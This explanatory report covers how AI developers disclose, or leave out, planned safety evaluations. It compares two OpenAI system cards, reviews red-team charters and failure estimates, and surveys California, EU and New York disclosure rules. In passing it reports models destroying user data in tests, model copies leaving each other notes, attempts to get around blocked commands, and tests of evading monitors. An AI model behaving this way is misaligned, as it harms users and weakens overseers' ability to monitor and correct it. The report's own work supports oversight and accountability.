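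| Danger | Planned | Done | Abandoned | Not started | Added and done | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological help for beginners | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18.5 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 21.5 |
| Sabotage by the model | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Manipulation of users | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 62 |

The testers completed 28 of the 40 planned charters, or 70 percent. This percentage measures how much of the planned work they finished and doesn't show what share of the model's dangers they examined. They spent only 8.5 of the 62 hours on sabotage and completed fewer than half of its charters. A company that concluded from this campaign that its model is unlikely to commit sabotage would have to explain why so little testing was enough.

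Larkmoor should also publish the text of the charters, or at least a short description of each, along with the reasons for abandoning any of them. If a tester gave up because the model refused every request, that is weak evidence that the safeguards work, but if the tester gave up because the test environment kept crashing, the company learned nothing about the model.

Larkmoor would need to change one of Bach's rules. When a tester spends almost the whole session on something outside the charter, the manager rewrites the charter to match what the tester did. The manager can put the original back in the folder for another session, but doesn't have to. That's fine for a team that only wants accurate records of its work, but in a public report, rewriting the charter would remove the evidence that a planned session never took place. Larkmoor should leave the original charter under "not started"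 and enter the new one under "added," with the date.

If the 18.5 hours of biology sessions produced no seriously dangerous help, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/18.5, or about 0.16 successes per hour, with 95 percent confidence. Similar testers might therefore still succeed about once every six hours, which is roughly how long the UK institute's experts needed for their jailbreak. The calculation assumes that every hour has the same chance of success. But people learn as they go, so one tester who works on an idea for 18 hours may get further than twelve testers who spend 90 minutes each. Bach lets a charter run over several sessions, and Larkmoor should do the same for difficult attacks.

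The number of hours spent testing means little without some description of the testers. The report should give their relevant experience, the model version, the safeguards that were active, and whether the testers could see the model's written reasoning. If a program carries out the attacks, the number of attempts and the amount of compute used are better measures of effort than hours.

### Estimating how many failures are new

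The session sheets will also give Larkmoor a record of failures, some of them repeats. How often failures repeat gives a clue to how many the testers have not yet seen. If they already know nearly every failure they record, they may have found almost everything their methods can find, but if most are new, many more remain to be found.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance is approximately n₁/N, where N is the number of recorded failures and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If Larkmoor has recorded 200 failures and 30 kinds appear exactly once, the chance is about 30/200, or 15 percent.

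This works because a failure in the collection would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if none of those were of the same kind. That is true of 30 of the 200 failures. If failures arrive at random, the next one should be new about as often.

The estimate is fairly rough because it is based on so few failures. If another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds remain. The 15 percent could come from one fairly common kind that the testers happened to miss, or from a thousand rare ones. It doesn't measure severity either, so the next new kind could be as minor as a rude joke or as serious as a recipe for nerve gas.

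Larkmoor also has to decide what counts as a kind of failure. If its analysts treat every different prompt as a separate kind, each of the 200 failures is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100 percent. If they put all the failures under "gave harmful advice," the estimate is zero. They should define the categories before counting and publish them with the result.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes each failure is an independent draw from an unchanging population, but red teamers don't work at random. Suppose one discovers that the model answers dangerous questions phrased as crossword clues, and spends the afternoon recording 100 variations. Larkmoor now has 300 failures, still with 30 kinds that appear once, so the estimate drops to 10 percent even though nobody has learned anything about the other kinds. If the company instead pays a bonus only for new discoveries,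 testers will stop reporting repeats, and the estimate will rise towards 100 percent.

Repairs also change the population of failures. Suppose Larkmoor fixes the most common kinds, which accounted for 100 of the 200 failures, and changes nothing else. About half as many failures now remain to be found, but they still include all the unseen kinds, so the chance that the next failure is of a new kind roughly doubles, from 15 to 30 percent.

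Attackers adapt even more deliberately than red teamers, because they notice what Larkmoor has blocked and search elsewhere. When one finds a method that works, others copy it, so a failure that was very rare in testing can become the most common one within days. The 15 percent is therefore a forecast for more testing of the same kind by the same people, and the company shouldn't present it as the risk of a surprise after release.

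The estimate is more reliable when people aren't hunting for failures. Larkmoor could have reviewers label the failures in a random sample of ordinary conversations, then apply the formula to those failures. The formula also suits fuzz testing, in which a program feeds large amounts of random input to the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE notes that coverage is hard to measure there too, and suggests judging the results statistically from the number of tests run.

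### What the new AI testing standard adds

In November 2025, ISO and IEC published TS 42119-2 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), a 34-page specification for applying the 29119 series to AI systems. Teams that follow it "shall" document their testing in accordance with the series, so its headings for deviations from the plan and for residual risks apply to AI systems too, as does Christie's complaint about paperwork.

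The specification also has separate clauses for common and for specialist measures of coverage. But a team begins by identifying risks rather than choosing a measure, using sources such as the system's functions and checklists of quality characteristics. It estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, then chooses tests to address the important risks. For example, if the team is concerned that a model performs poorly, it might add a stage of testing for the model on its own, before the programmers connect it to the rest of the system.

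ISO/IEC acknowledges that testing cannot address every risk a team identifies. It also calls for teams to repeat the initial model tests periodically after release to detect changes in performance. This is good advice, but repeating those tests will not uncover dangers that they do not measure.

In effect, the list of risks becomes the denominator. That suits AI better than a count of code lines, and it is roughly what Larkmoor did when it grouped its 40 evaluations by danger. The weakness is that the testers write the list. ISO/IEC/IEEE's example of a measure of residual risk compares the number of risks identified with the number treated. Suppose Larkmoor identifies ten risks and treats all ten, while a more imaginative competitor identifies 25 and treats 22. Larkmoor scores 100 percent and the competitor scores 88 percent, even though the competitor has treated more than twice as many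 risks. A developer that reports such a ratio should print the whole list beside it so that readers can look for missing risks.

TS 42119-2 leaves red teaming to TS 42119-7, another part of the series, and text systems based on generative AI to TS 42119-8. This division makes sense because testers can list most of the relevant inputs for a model with a fairly narrow purpose, such as a bank's model for credit decisions, but not for a chatbot. Chatbot testers need guidance on describing a search that has no natural end.

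### Listed gaps, described effort and unknown dangers

Larkmoor can list any omitted work that someone had planned in writing. This includes the laboratory trial, the 240 missing runs of the file deletion test, the eight charters that nobody started, and any untested pair of values in a grid that the company defined. A reader who has the original plan can check whether the list is complete.

For an exploratory session, Larkmoor can report the charter, the hours, the testers' skills and what they found, but it can't list the prompts they might have tried with another day or a better idea. A statement that red teamers "found no serious problems" should therefore count for very little on its own. If Larkmoor also describes the effort, readers can at least judge whether someone with more time or skill would probably have found more.

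Some omissions will go unnoticed, as happened with the copies of the model that left notes for one another. People who work together tend to overlook the same things, so Larkmoor can make such omissions rarer by asking outsiders to write some of the charters before seeing its own list. It could also set aside a fifth of its sessions for testers to use however they like.

Larkmoor can measure how much its planners missed only in hindsight. After six months, it could compare each serious incident with the old plan and charters. Suppose 16 of 25 incidents involved a danger with its own row in the status table, five involved one that only a charter had mentioned, and four involved one that appeared nowhere. Those four would give the company a rough measure of what it had missed, though the count would leave out any harm that nobody noticed or reported. Even so, Larkmoor should publish the four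 incidents in its next system card, along with the evaluations it added in response.

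## Checking a published system card for missing evaluations

Until developers publish status tables, an outsider who wants to know which evaluations are missing from a system card has to work out which ones to expect. Most of the work needs only public documents:

1. List the expected evaluations, using the developer's safety framework, its previous system card and any promises about future testing.
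2. Look for each one in the new card, going by what a test measures, since names change.
3. Compare the model version, safeguards, settings and number of questions with those in the previous card.
4. Look for results from outside evaluators, both in the card and on their own websites.
5. Ask the developer about anything still missing.
6. Record what turned up and where. "No result found" is accurate after a thorough search, but "not tested" requires evidence that nobody ran the test.

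Two OpenAI system cards make a good example. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, covers three models, the most capable of which is GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra card followed eight weeks later, on September 3.

### Building the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds little to the list. OpenAI reports results for Astra on all three dangers in the framework, but a single test for each would have been enough to do that. The July card is much more useful because it names dozens of tests and includes promises about later cards.

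One promise concerns deployment simulation, in which OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations and uses another program to label the results. In July, OpenAI used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules or mislead users in ChatGPT. It could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what had happened because it had since changed the method, and it wrote that it would "prioritize being able to do so for future system cards." A reader would therefore expect the September card to contain a new ChatGPT forecast and perhaps a check of the previous one.

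OpenAI also promised in July to improve how it reports results based on very few cases. It kept this promise at least in part by raising the minimum from two positive cases to three in September. Such promises are weaker than a test plan, but they are dated and public, and few readers go back to them.

The list should also include documents published between the two cards. On August 3, OpenAI updated the July card with results from GPT-Red, a program that searches for successful prompt injections. Someone who had saved only the original version would wrongly count these tests as new in September. OpenAI first published dedicated tests for users under 18 in an August update to GPT-5.6. A test that seems to be missing may also be in a later document. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects its cards, lists an addendum to the Astra card and another to the card for GPT-6 Luna.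 The outsider should therefore note the date of each document and keep a copy.

### Tests kept, added and gone

This table compares the two cards. It leaves out tests of safeguards such as filters and account bans, and counts each outside evaluator's set of tests as one.

| Area | In both cards | New since July | No result for Astra | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Disallowed content, images, health, mental health, factual errors | Users under 18, harmful requests to agents | Forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT; first-person fairness | None |
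| Attacks on the model | Jailbreaks over several turns, GPT-Red | A fixed set of jailbreaks | Connectors; Search and Function-Calling | Saturated |
| Behavior as an agent | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI, monitoring and control of written reasoning | Respect for restrictions, deception, office tasks, contact with other agents, evading monitors | Forecast of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT; accidental data destruction; asking for confirmation | None |
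| Biology | Four tests for the High level, one for Critical, SecureBio's tests | Three tests for Critical | None; two retired tests appear one last time | Flaws in the retired tests |
| Cyberattacks | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, tests by the security firm Irregular | SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench, a newer ExploitBench set | Capture the Flag; CVE-Bench; VulnLMP; UK AISI's cyber tests | Saturated (Capture the Flag, CVE-Bench); replaced (VulnLMP); none (UK AISI) |
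| AI research | Five tests | None | None | None needed |

Eleven tests from July have no result for Astra, and OpenAI explains five of these gaps. The September card adds many more tests than it omits, especially on how the model behaves as an agent, so OpenAI did not cut back on testing overall.

When a system card explains why a test was dropped, the explanation is worth checking against earlier models' scores. OpenAI says that recent models had saturated both of the older prompt injection tests. The three GPT-5.6 models had saturated Connectors, where they resisted at least 99.9 percent of attacks. But on Search and Function-Calling, Sol scored 91.0 percent, Terra 94.6 percent and Luna 89.7 percent. Sol, the most capable of the three, still failed about one time in eleven, so that test was not saturated in July. Astra may have scored close to 100 percent on it, and the remaining GPT-Red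 tests are probably harder. However, OpenAI didn't publish a final score for Astra on the old test, although it published final scores for the two biology tests it retired.

### Six gaps without an explanation

The first-person fairness test checks for harmful stereotypes. A simulated user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. Across more than 600 prompts, another model judges whether replies to typically male and typically female names differ in harmful ways. The September card contains no similar test and no explanation for its absence. OpenAI may have dropped the test, run it without publishing the result, or reported it in another document.

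Astra's September card also omits the two ChatGPT forecasts promised in July. It has no forecast of how often Astra would break content rules in ordinary use. In July, OpenAI had predicted that replies breaking its rules on sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of the total. Both figures are low, but a reader of the card cannot tell whether the increase continued. OpenAI still used the method with Astra, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks.

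The test of accidental data destruction best shows why a missing result does not mean a missing test. In July, OpenAI placed a user's edits in a project and scored whether the model could finish a coding task without overwriting them. Astra has no such score. The new office tests include a category for destructive actions, where Astra scored 0.0 percent, but they mainly cover programs such as email and project management.

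The chapter on monitoring contains evidence that OpenAI tested Astra on this anyway. In the monitoring tests, one model performs a task and a second model tries to detect misbehavior from the first model's written reasoning. One of these tests, called Destructive Actions, is based on the data destruction test, and OpenAI reports that monitors were worse at catching Astra in it than at catching Sol. To measure this, a grader had to label the runs in which the model did damage. OpenAI also leaves out results based on fewer than three positive cases, so Astra must have done damage at least three times in most of the reasoning settings. OpenAI therefore almost certainly knows how often Astra destroyed data in this test, although it published only how often the monitor noticed.

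The September card also has no separate score for whether models ask for confirmation when they should, but OpenAI ran its office tests both with and without a policy telling the model when to ask. The policy reduced Astra's rate of bad outcomes from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. This is related evidence, but it does not show how often Astra asked for permission when it was supposed to.

The last of the six gaps involves an outside evaluator, UK AISI. In July, OpenAI published the institute's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. The September card includes the institute's work on Astra's alignment and on how easily its reasoning can be monitored, but no results from the network simulations, even though Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

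UK AISI found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing, and warned that this could undermine monitoring it "intends to use during cyber evaluations." The institute was apparently still planning cyber tests then. It may have finished them after the release or published them itself, which is why the fourth step includes evaluators' own websites. The gap probably had little effect on the release decision, because OpenAI had already assigned Astra its highest danger level based on other tests. It would matter much more for a model that a developer had placed just below a threshold.

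### The same name on a different test

Tests that appear in both cards can still differ. These five changed between July and September:

| Test | July | September | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 350 questions | 322 questions | None |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package DNA | 1,000 sequences to predict, with a graphics processor | 1,100 sequences, without one | None |
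| ExploitGym | Limits of two and six hours | No time limit, a token limit, no internet access | Working offline reduces cheating and escapes |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | GPT-5 Thinking is the monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol is the monitor | None |
| Control of written reasoning | Five datasets | Three datasets | Results closely match the full set |

In July, Sol answered 55.5 percent of the virology questions correctly, and in September, Astra scored 55.78 percent. These figures don't show which model is better. If the 322 questions Astra answered are a subset of the original 350, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 51 to 59 percent, depending on its answers to the other 28. Both scores are far above the 31 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, so the missing questions don't affect its conclusion about danger.

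The virus-shell test is more puzzling because OpenAI gives Sol's score as 0.529 in both cards, although the number of sequences and the equipment apparently changed between them. Perhaps the test stayed the same and someone corrected its description, or perhaps OpenAI printed an old score beside a new test, but an outsider would have to ask OpenAI to find out.

Results from outside evaluators need the same care. On a SecureBio test in which models rebuild published biological AI systems, a version of Sol without safeguards scored 85 percent in July. In the September comparison, a similar version of Astra scored 83 percent and Sol scored only 69 percent on the same six tasks. The tasks or the version of Sol had presumably changed, so it is safer to compare two models within one card than to take each model's score from its own card.

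A single card can contain results from two versions of the same test. OpenAI updated several alignment tests on September 22 and added the new results in an appendix to the Astra card. On a test of whether a model tries to get around a blocked command, Sol's failure rate was 5 percent in the main text and 7.3 percent in the appendix, although the model hadn't become any worse.

Safeguards can make a much bigger difference. OpenAI measured how often Astra would complete requests to write a demonstration attack for a known security flaw. It completed 2.4 percent of them with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The low figure is relevant to the risk from ordinary users, and the high one to the risk if someone gets past the safeguards or steals a vetted account.

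In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, make a general case for publishing safety results both with and without safeguards. They reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely evaluated models both ways. If a system card reports only one of the two results, an outsider can tell that the other is missing, but not whether the test was never run or its result was never published. If the card reports neither, this check won't reveal the gap.

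Reasoning settings can also explain a difference. In its August update, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices make sense, but anyone comparing an August safety score with one from another card should check that the settings match.

### Asking the developer and recording the answer

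A vague question such as "Did you test the model thoroughly?" invites a vague answer. It is better to name one test, one model and one period. These questions would follow from the comparison:

| Item | What the documents show | Question for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First-person fairness | A result in July, none in September | Did anyone run this test on any version of Astra before September 3? If not, who decided that, and why? |
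| Data destruction | No score, but graded runs in a related setting | In what share of those runs did Astra destroy protected edits? |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | Results in July, only a mention of future tests in September | Had the institute agreed to run these tests before release? |
| Virology questions | 350 questions in July, 322 in September | Which questions did OpenAI remove, and what does Sol score on the rest? |

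The outsider should also send the third question to UK AISI, since either the developer or AISI's staff may be free to answer when the other isn't.

An outsider can sometimes answer a question by following a card's references to earlier cards, without emailing the developer. When OpenAI left GPT-6 Luna out of the tests of control over written reasoning, it cited its previous cards. In the July card, OpenAI wrote that it ran these tests only on Sol and Terra. It gave technical reasons for excluding one type of instruction but did not explain why it left out GPT-5.6 Luna. The outsider could then check earlier cards or ask OpenAI.

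A developer may say that it ran the test, that it didn't, or that it won't say. It may also not reply, as when Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which of o1's scores belonged to another version. The record should distinguish these cases and include the date and exact wording of any answer. A useful entry might read: "No result in the September 3 card or its appendices. Asked on October 1. No reply by October 15." That entry stays correct even if someone at the company later produces a result, whereas "OpenAI did not test for bias" might have been false when it was written.

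The developer's answer isn't proof either. If the developer says it ran the test and found nothing unusual, an unpublished result probably exists, but the outsider still doesn't know what it is. The developer could settle the matter by publishing the score, the model version and the date of the run. If the developer says nobody ran the test, the outsider still has to find out whether anyone had planned to.

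This caution is partly about fairness, but it also protects the person asking, because a company that can disprove one accusation can more easily dismiss the others, including the correct ones.

### What surveys of many reports can detect

Comparing two cards closely takes a lot of work, so researchers who study many reports usually score them against a fixed list of questions. The most detailed example for biology and chemistry is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It applies STREAM, a reporting checklist that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the checklist, so the developers could not have followed it.

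For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were satisfied at least partially by at least one report, and eight of those were satisfied fully. No report satisfied the other seven. None gave a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

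Descriptions of individual tests scored lower than those totals suggest. OpenAI's description of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, and its description of a set of long-form biology questions met 8 of 22. The best descriptions in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and those in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also show why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, but it had used an easier form in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement in a dangerous skill that the easier form did not show.

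This method is good at finding poorly described tests but can't find omitted ones, because the analysts score only the tests in the report. It may even reward omission. The average of OpenAI's two scores above is about 46 percent, but it would have been 55 percent if OpenAI had left the long-form questions out of its report. The survey also excludes red teaming and trials with human participants, so it would not have covered Larkmoor's laboratory trial even if the company had published it.

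In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items, including its justifications, its limitations, who did the testing and what access the testers had. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and what the evaluation covered (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity, which includes how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind reports averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

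Staufer and colleagues scored how thorough the reporting was, not how good the tests were. A developer could therefore earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying the lack of review. This is also the right incentive for missing tests, because it would reward developers for admitting a gap. But the scorers had no list of planned tests to compare with the reports, so although they could notice that a report didn't discuss its limitations, they couldn't tell that a developer had dropped a planned six-week trial.

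The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, comes closer to detecting missing tests because it compares companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. If three companies can test for a danger, it is reasonable to ask why the other four haven't reported doing so. The comparison can reveal that a company reported no tests in a whole area, but one missing test among ten would hardly change the result, and it can't distinguish a company that tests privately from one that doesn't test.

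The 2026 surveys have similar limits. Campsie and colleagues counted the tests in 22 cards, which can show that one card has fewer tests than another but not whether the developer had planned more. Reuel and colleagues searched a large collection of public results for links to test plans and found none.

A survey to find missing tests would follow each developer through several cards. For each pair of cards, the researchers would count the tests that disappeared and how many of those the developer explained. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, eleven tests disappeared and five were explained. This figure would be easy to compare over time, and a developer could improve it just by adding a sentence to explain each test it drops. It would still leave out any new test that the developer planned and then abandoned, because it would never have appeared in a card.

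### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive model for people who want the best possible performance on complex tasks. The system card covered only Thinking. Two outside researchers then wrote in a blog post that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

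They found the problem by accident. While testing models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and spent $6,000 on it. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it did about as well without tools as a leading Anthropic model did with them. When they looked for official safety results to compare with theirs, they found none. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for that release, lists an Instant and a Thinking model but not Pro.

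The researchers thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters also protected Pro. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but said they would bet significant money that it had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking. Their main concern was that outsiders were getting a false picture of what the best models could do.

A reader replied that Pro probably used the same underlying model as Thinking, run several times in parallel, with extra software to select or combine the answers. OpenAI had already referred readers to the o3 card when it released o3-pro in 2025, because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, it said that it had not repeated the GPT-5 Thinking evaluations for the Pro version because the existing results were "strong proxies".

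The researchers corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably Thinking with extra software, that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that others had noticed it before them. They also crossed out their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the issue. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had written that if the company had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because it expected similar results, it should say so, while Mowshowitz had wanted o3-pro's own scores.

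But the correction answered only part of the original complaint. As the researchers pointed out, OpenAI had made an exception in the GPT-5 card by also running the biological evaluations on the Pro version, because running a model in parallel can raise its scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the High threshold. By the same reasoning, a reader might have expected separate biological results for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's statements about the earlier models did not show whether it had run such tests, or had considered them and decided they were unnecessary.

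Nobody in the discussion could settle this from public documents. OpenAI might have planned to rely on the results for Thinking. It might have scheduled biological tests for Pro and run out of time, or run them and left out the scores. The researchers had bet on what OpenAI did internally, but they had no agreed way to find out who won.

A published plan could have covered Pro in two lines: "General safety tests: inferred from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which uses the same underlying model. Biological tests: run separately on Pro." The missing biological scores would then have been a deviation that OpenAI had to explain. If the second line had instead read "also inferred from Thinking," no test would have been missing, and the critics could have gone straight to asking whether the inference was sound. Answering that would still have required running the same biological tests on both systems and comparing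 the scores.

The next month, OpenAI explained its use of proxy results for Pro in the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card itself.

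## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

None of the three main laws on advanced AI models requires developers to list every safety evaluation they planned but did not run. The laws differ in what developers must disclose and in whether they must disclose it to the public or only to a regulator.

| Law | Must a developer name an unperformed evaluation? | Who would learn of it |
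|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not directly, but skipping a test that the developer's own framework promises breaks the law | The public, if the developer mentions it |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Only if no independent outside evaluator took part; other duties are implied | The AI Office, an EU regulator; the public may get a summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Not directly; the duty is implied, as in California | The public, if the developer mentions it |

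Before these laws, companies reported on testing because they had promised to. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted. Nobody could enforce these promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later.

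### California: following a published framework

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The state's attorney general enforces it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers," whose models take the most computing power to train and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

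California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews assessments before deciding to deploy a model. It must "implement" and "comply with" that framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

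The law binds each company to the rules it writes for itself, but does not prescribe any tests. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, had made its six-week laboratory trial a condition of release in its published framework. Releasing the model without the trial would break the law, whether or not the system card mentioned it. If the framework promised only "appropriate human testing," Larkmoor could probably comply with a much weaker test. If the trial appeared only in an internal schedule, this part of the law would not apply to it. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague.

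By the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Besides basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, the report has to summarize:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
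- any other steps the developer took to fulfill the framework

All four items concern work that took place. If Larkmoor ran its trial as part of an assessment under its framework, it would have to summarize the result even if it disliked it, but if it canceled the trial in August, it would have nothing to summarize. The law is much stricter about unpublished evaluations than about ones that were never run, which gives a manager who expects a bad result a legal reason to cancel the test before it starts.

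The reporting duty also covers only catastrophic risks, broadly those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Many of the tests that appear in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 but not in its card for GPT-6 Astra fall outside this duty. For example, a test of whether a chatbot stereotypes people based on their names has no obvious connection to a catastrophe, although the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on corporate networks plausibly have one.

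Developers may remove text from these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. So a company has to tell readers that something is missing if it blacks out a paragraph about a test, but not if it never ran the test.

### Misleading statements and penalties

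California also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. This rule can apply to an omission. Suppose Larkmoor's framework requires the laboratory trial, nobody ran it, and Larkmoor's card reads, "We completed our biological risk assessment in line with our framework." That sentence is false. If the framework did not require the trial, the sentence may be true, but a prosecutor could still argue that it misleads readers about the evidence.

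A card that never mentions the trial is harder to challenge, because the rule applies to statements. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers added this exemption in the same round of revisions that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and is now capped at $1 million. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, one maximum fine would be about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it would be a much smaller share. A public finding that a company had misled people about its testing might cost it more than the fine.

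Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, normally every three months. The summaries cover assessments that were made, so a developer that skipped one has no clear duty to report that it did.

### The European Union: a detailed report for the regulator

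Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Those who follow its Safety and Security chapter must provide far more detail than California requires.

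A developer that signs up to the chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods, the scoring and comparisons between model versions
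- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and other resources that internal and outside testers had
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- the safeguards and their limitations

The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

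"All" results would include Larkmoor's withheld trial, so the AI Office should receive it even if the public never does. The item on resources given to evaluators could also reveal rushed testing. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, though not as a required minimum. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report. OpenAI would have to describe the resources it gave these evaluators.

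The list has no item for tests that were not run. The closest requirement concerns outside evaluators. The Code requires qualified, independent evaluators to test for each systemic risk unless the model is similar to another that the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If no outside evaluator took part, the Model Report must justify this under one of the two exceptions, which do not include running out of time.

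The duty to explain why no outside evaluator was used works much like a variance entry in a software test report, but it may leave a gap. The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each risk, while the duty to explain applies "if no independent external evaluator was involved." A developer that hired outside specialists in biology but nobody to test for manipulation could argue that it did not have to explain the omission.

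Two other rules imply a duty to record a dropped test. At least once a year, a developer must assess whether it has followed its own framework, noting "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence." If Larkmoor's framework required the laboratory trial, this assessment would need to mention that the trial was skipped. The developer must also record key decisions in its risk assessment and show those records to the AI Office on request. But the Code does not expressly require the developer to send the yearly assessment to the AI Office. Even if an official reads it, the model might already have been replaced, since new models can come out within weeks of each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

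CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the chapter's risk management rules go "far beyond current industry practices." But its public disclosure rules are weaker than California's. A developer publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks," and can remove sensitive material. The summary only needs to describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

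People outside the AI Office may learn more from independent researchers, who could run a test that the developer skipped and publish the result. After release, developers must normally give enough of these researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that follows the Code cannot retaliate against researchers who keep to its conditions, and usually cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

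### When a developer may rely on a similar model

The Code sets conditions for relying on a related model instead of fully testing a new one. The related model must first qualify as a "safe reference model." Either it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or the developer has completed the full risk assessment for it and given the AI Office its Model Report. The developer must also know the model in detail, and there must be no other reason to doubt its safety.

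The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. On relevant up-to-date benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, behavior or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

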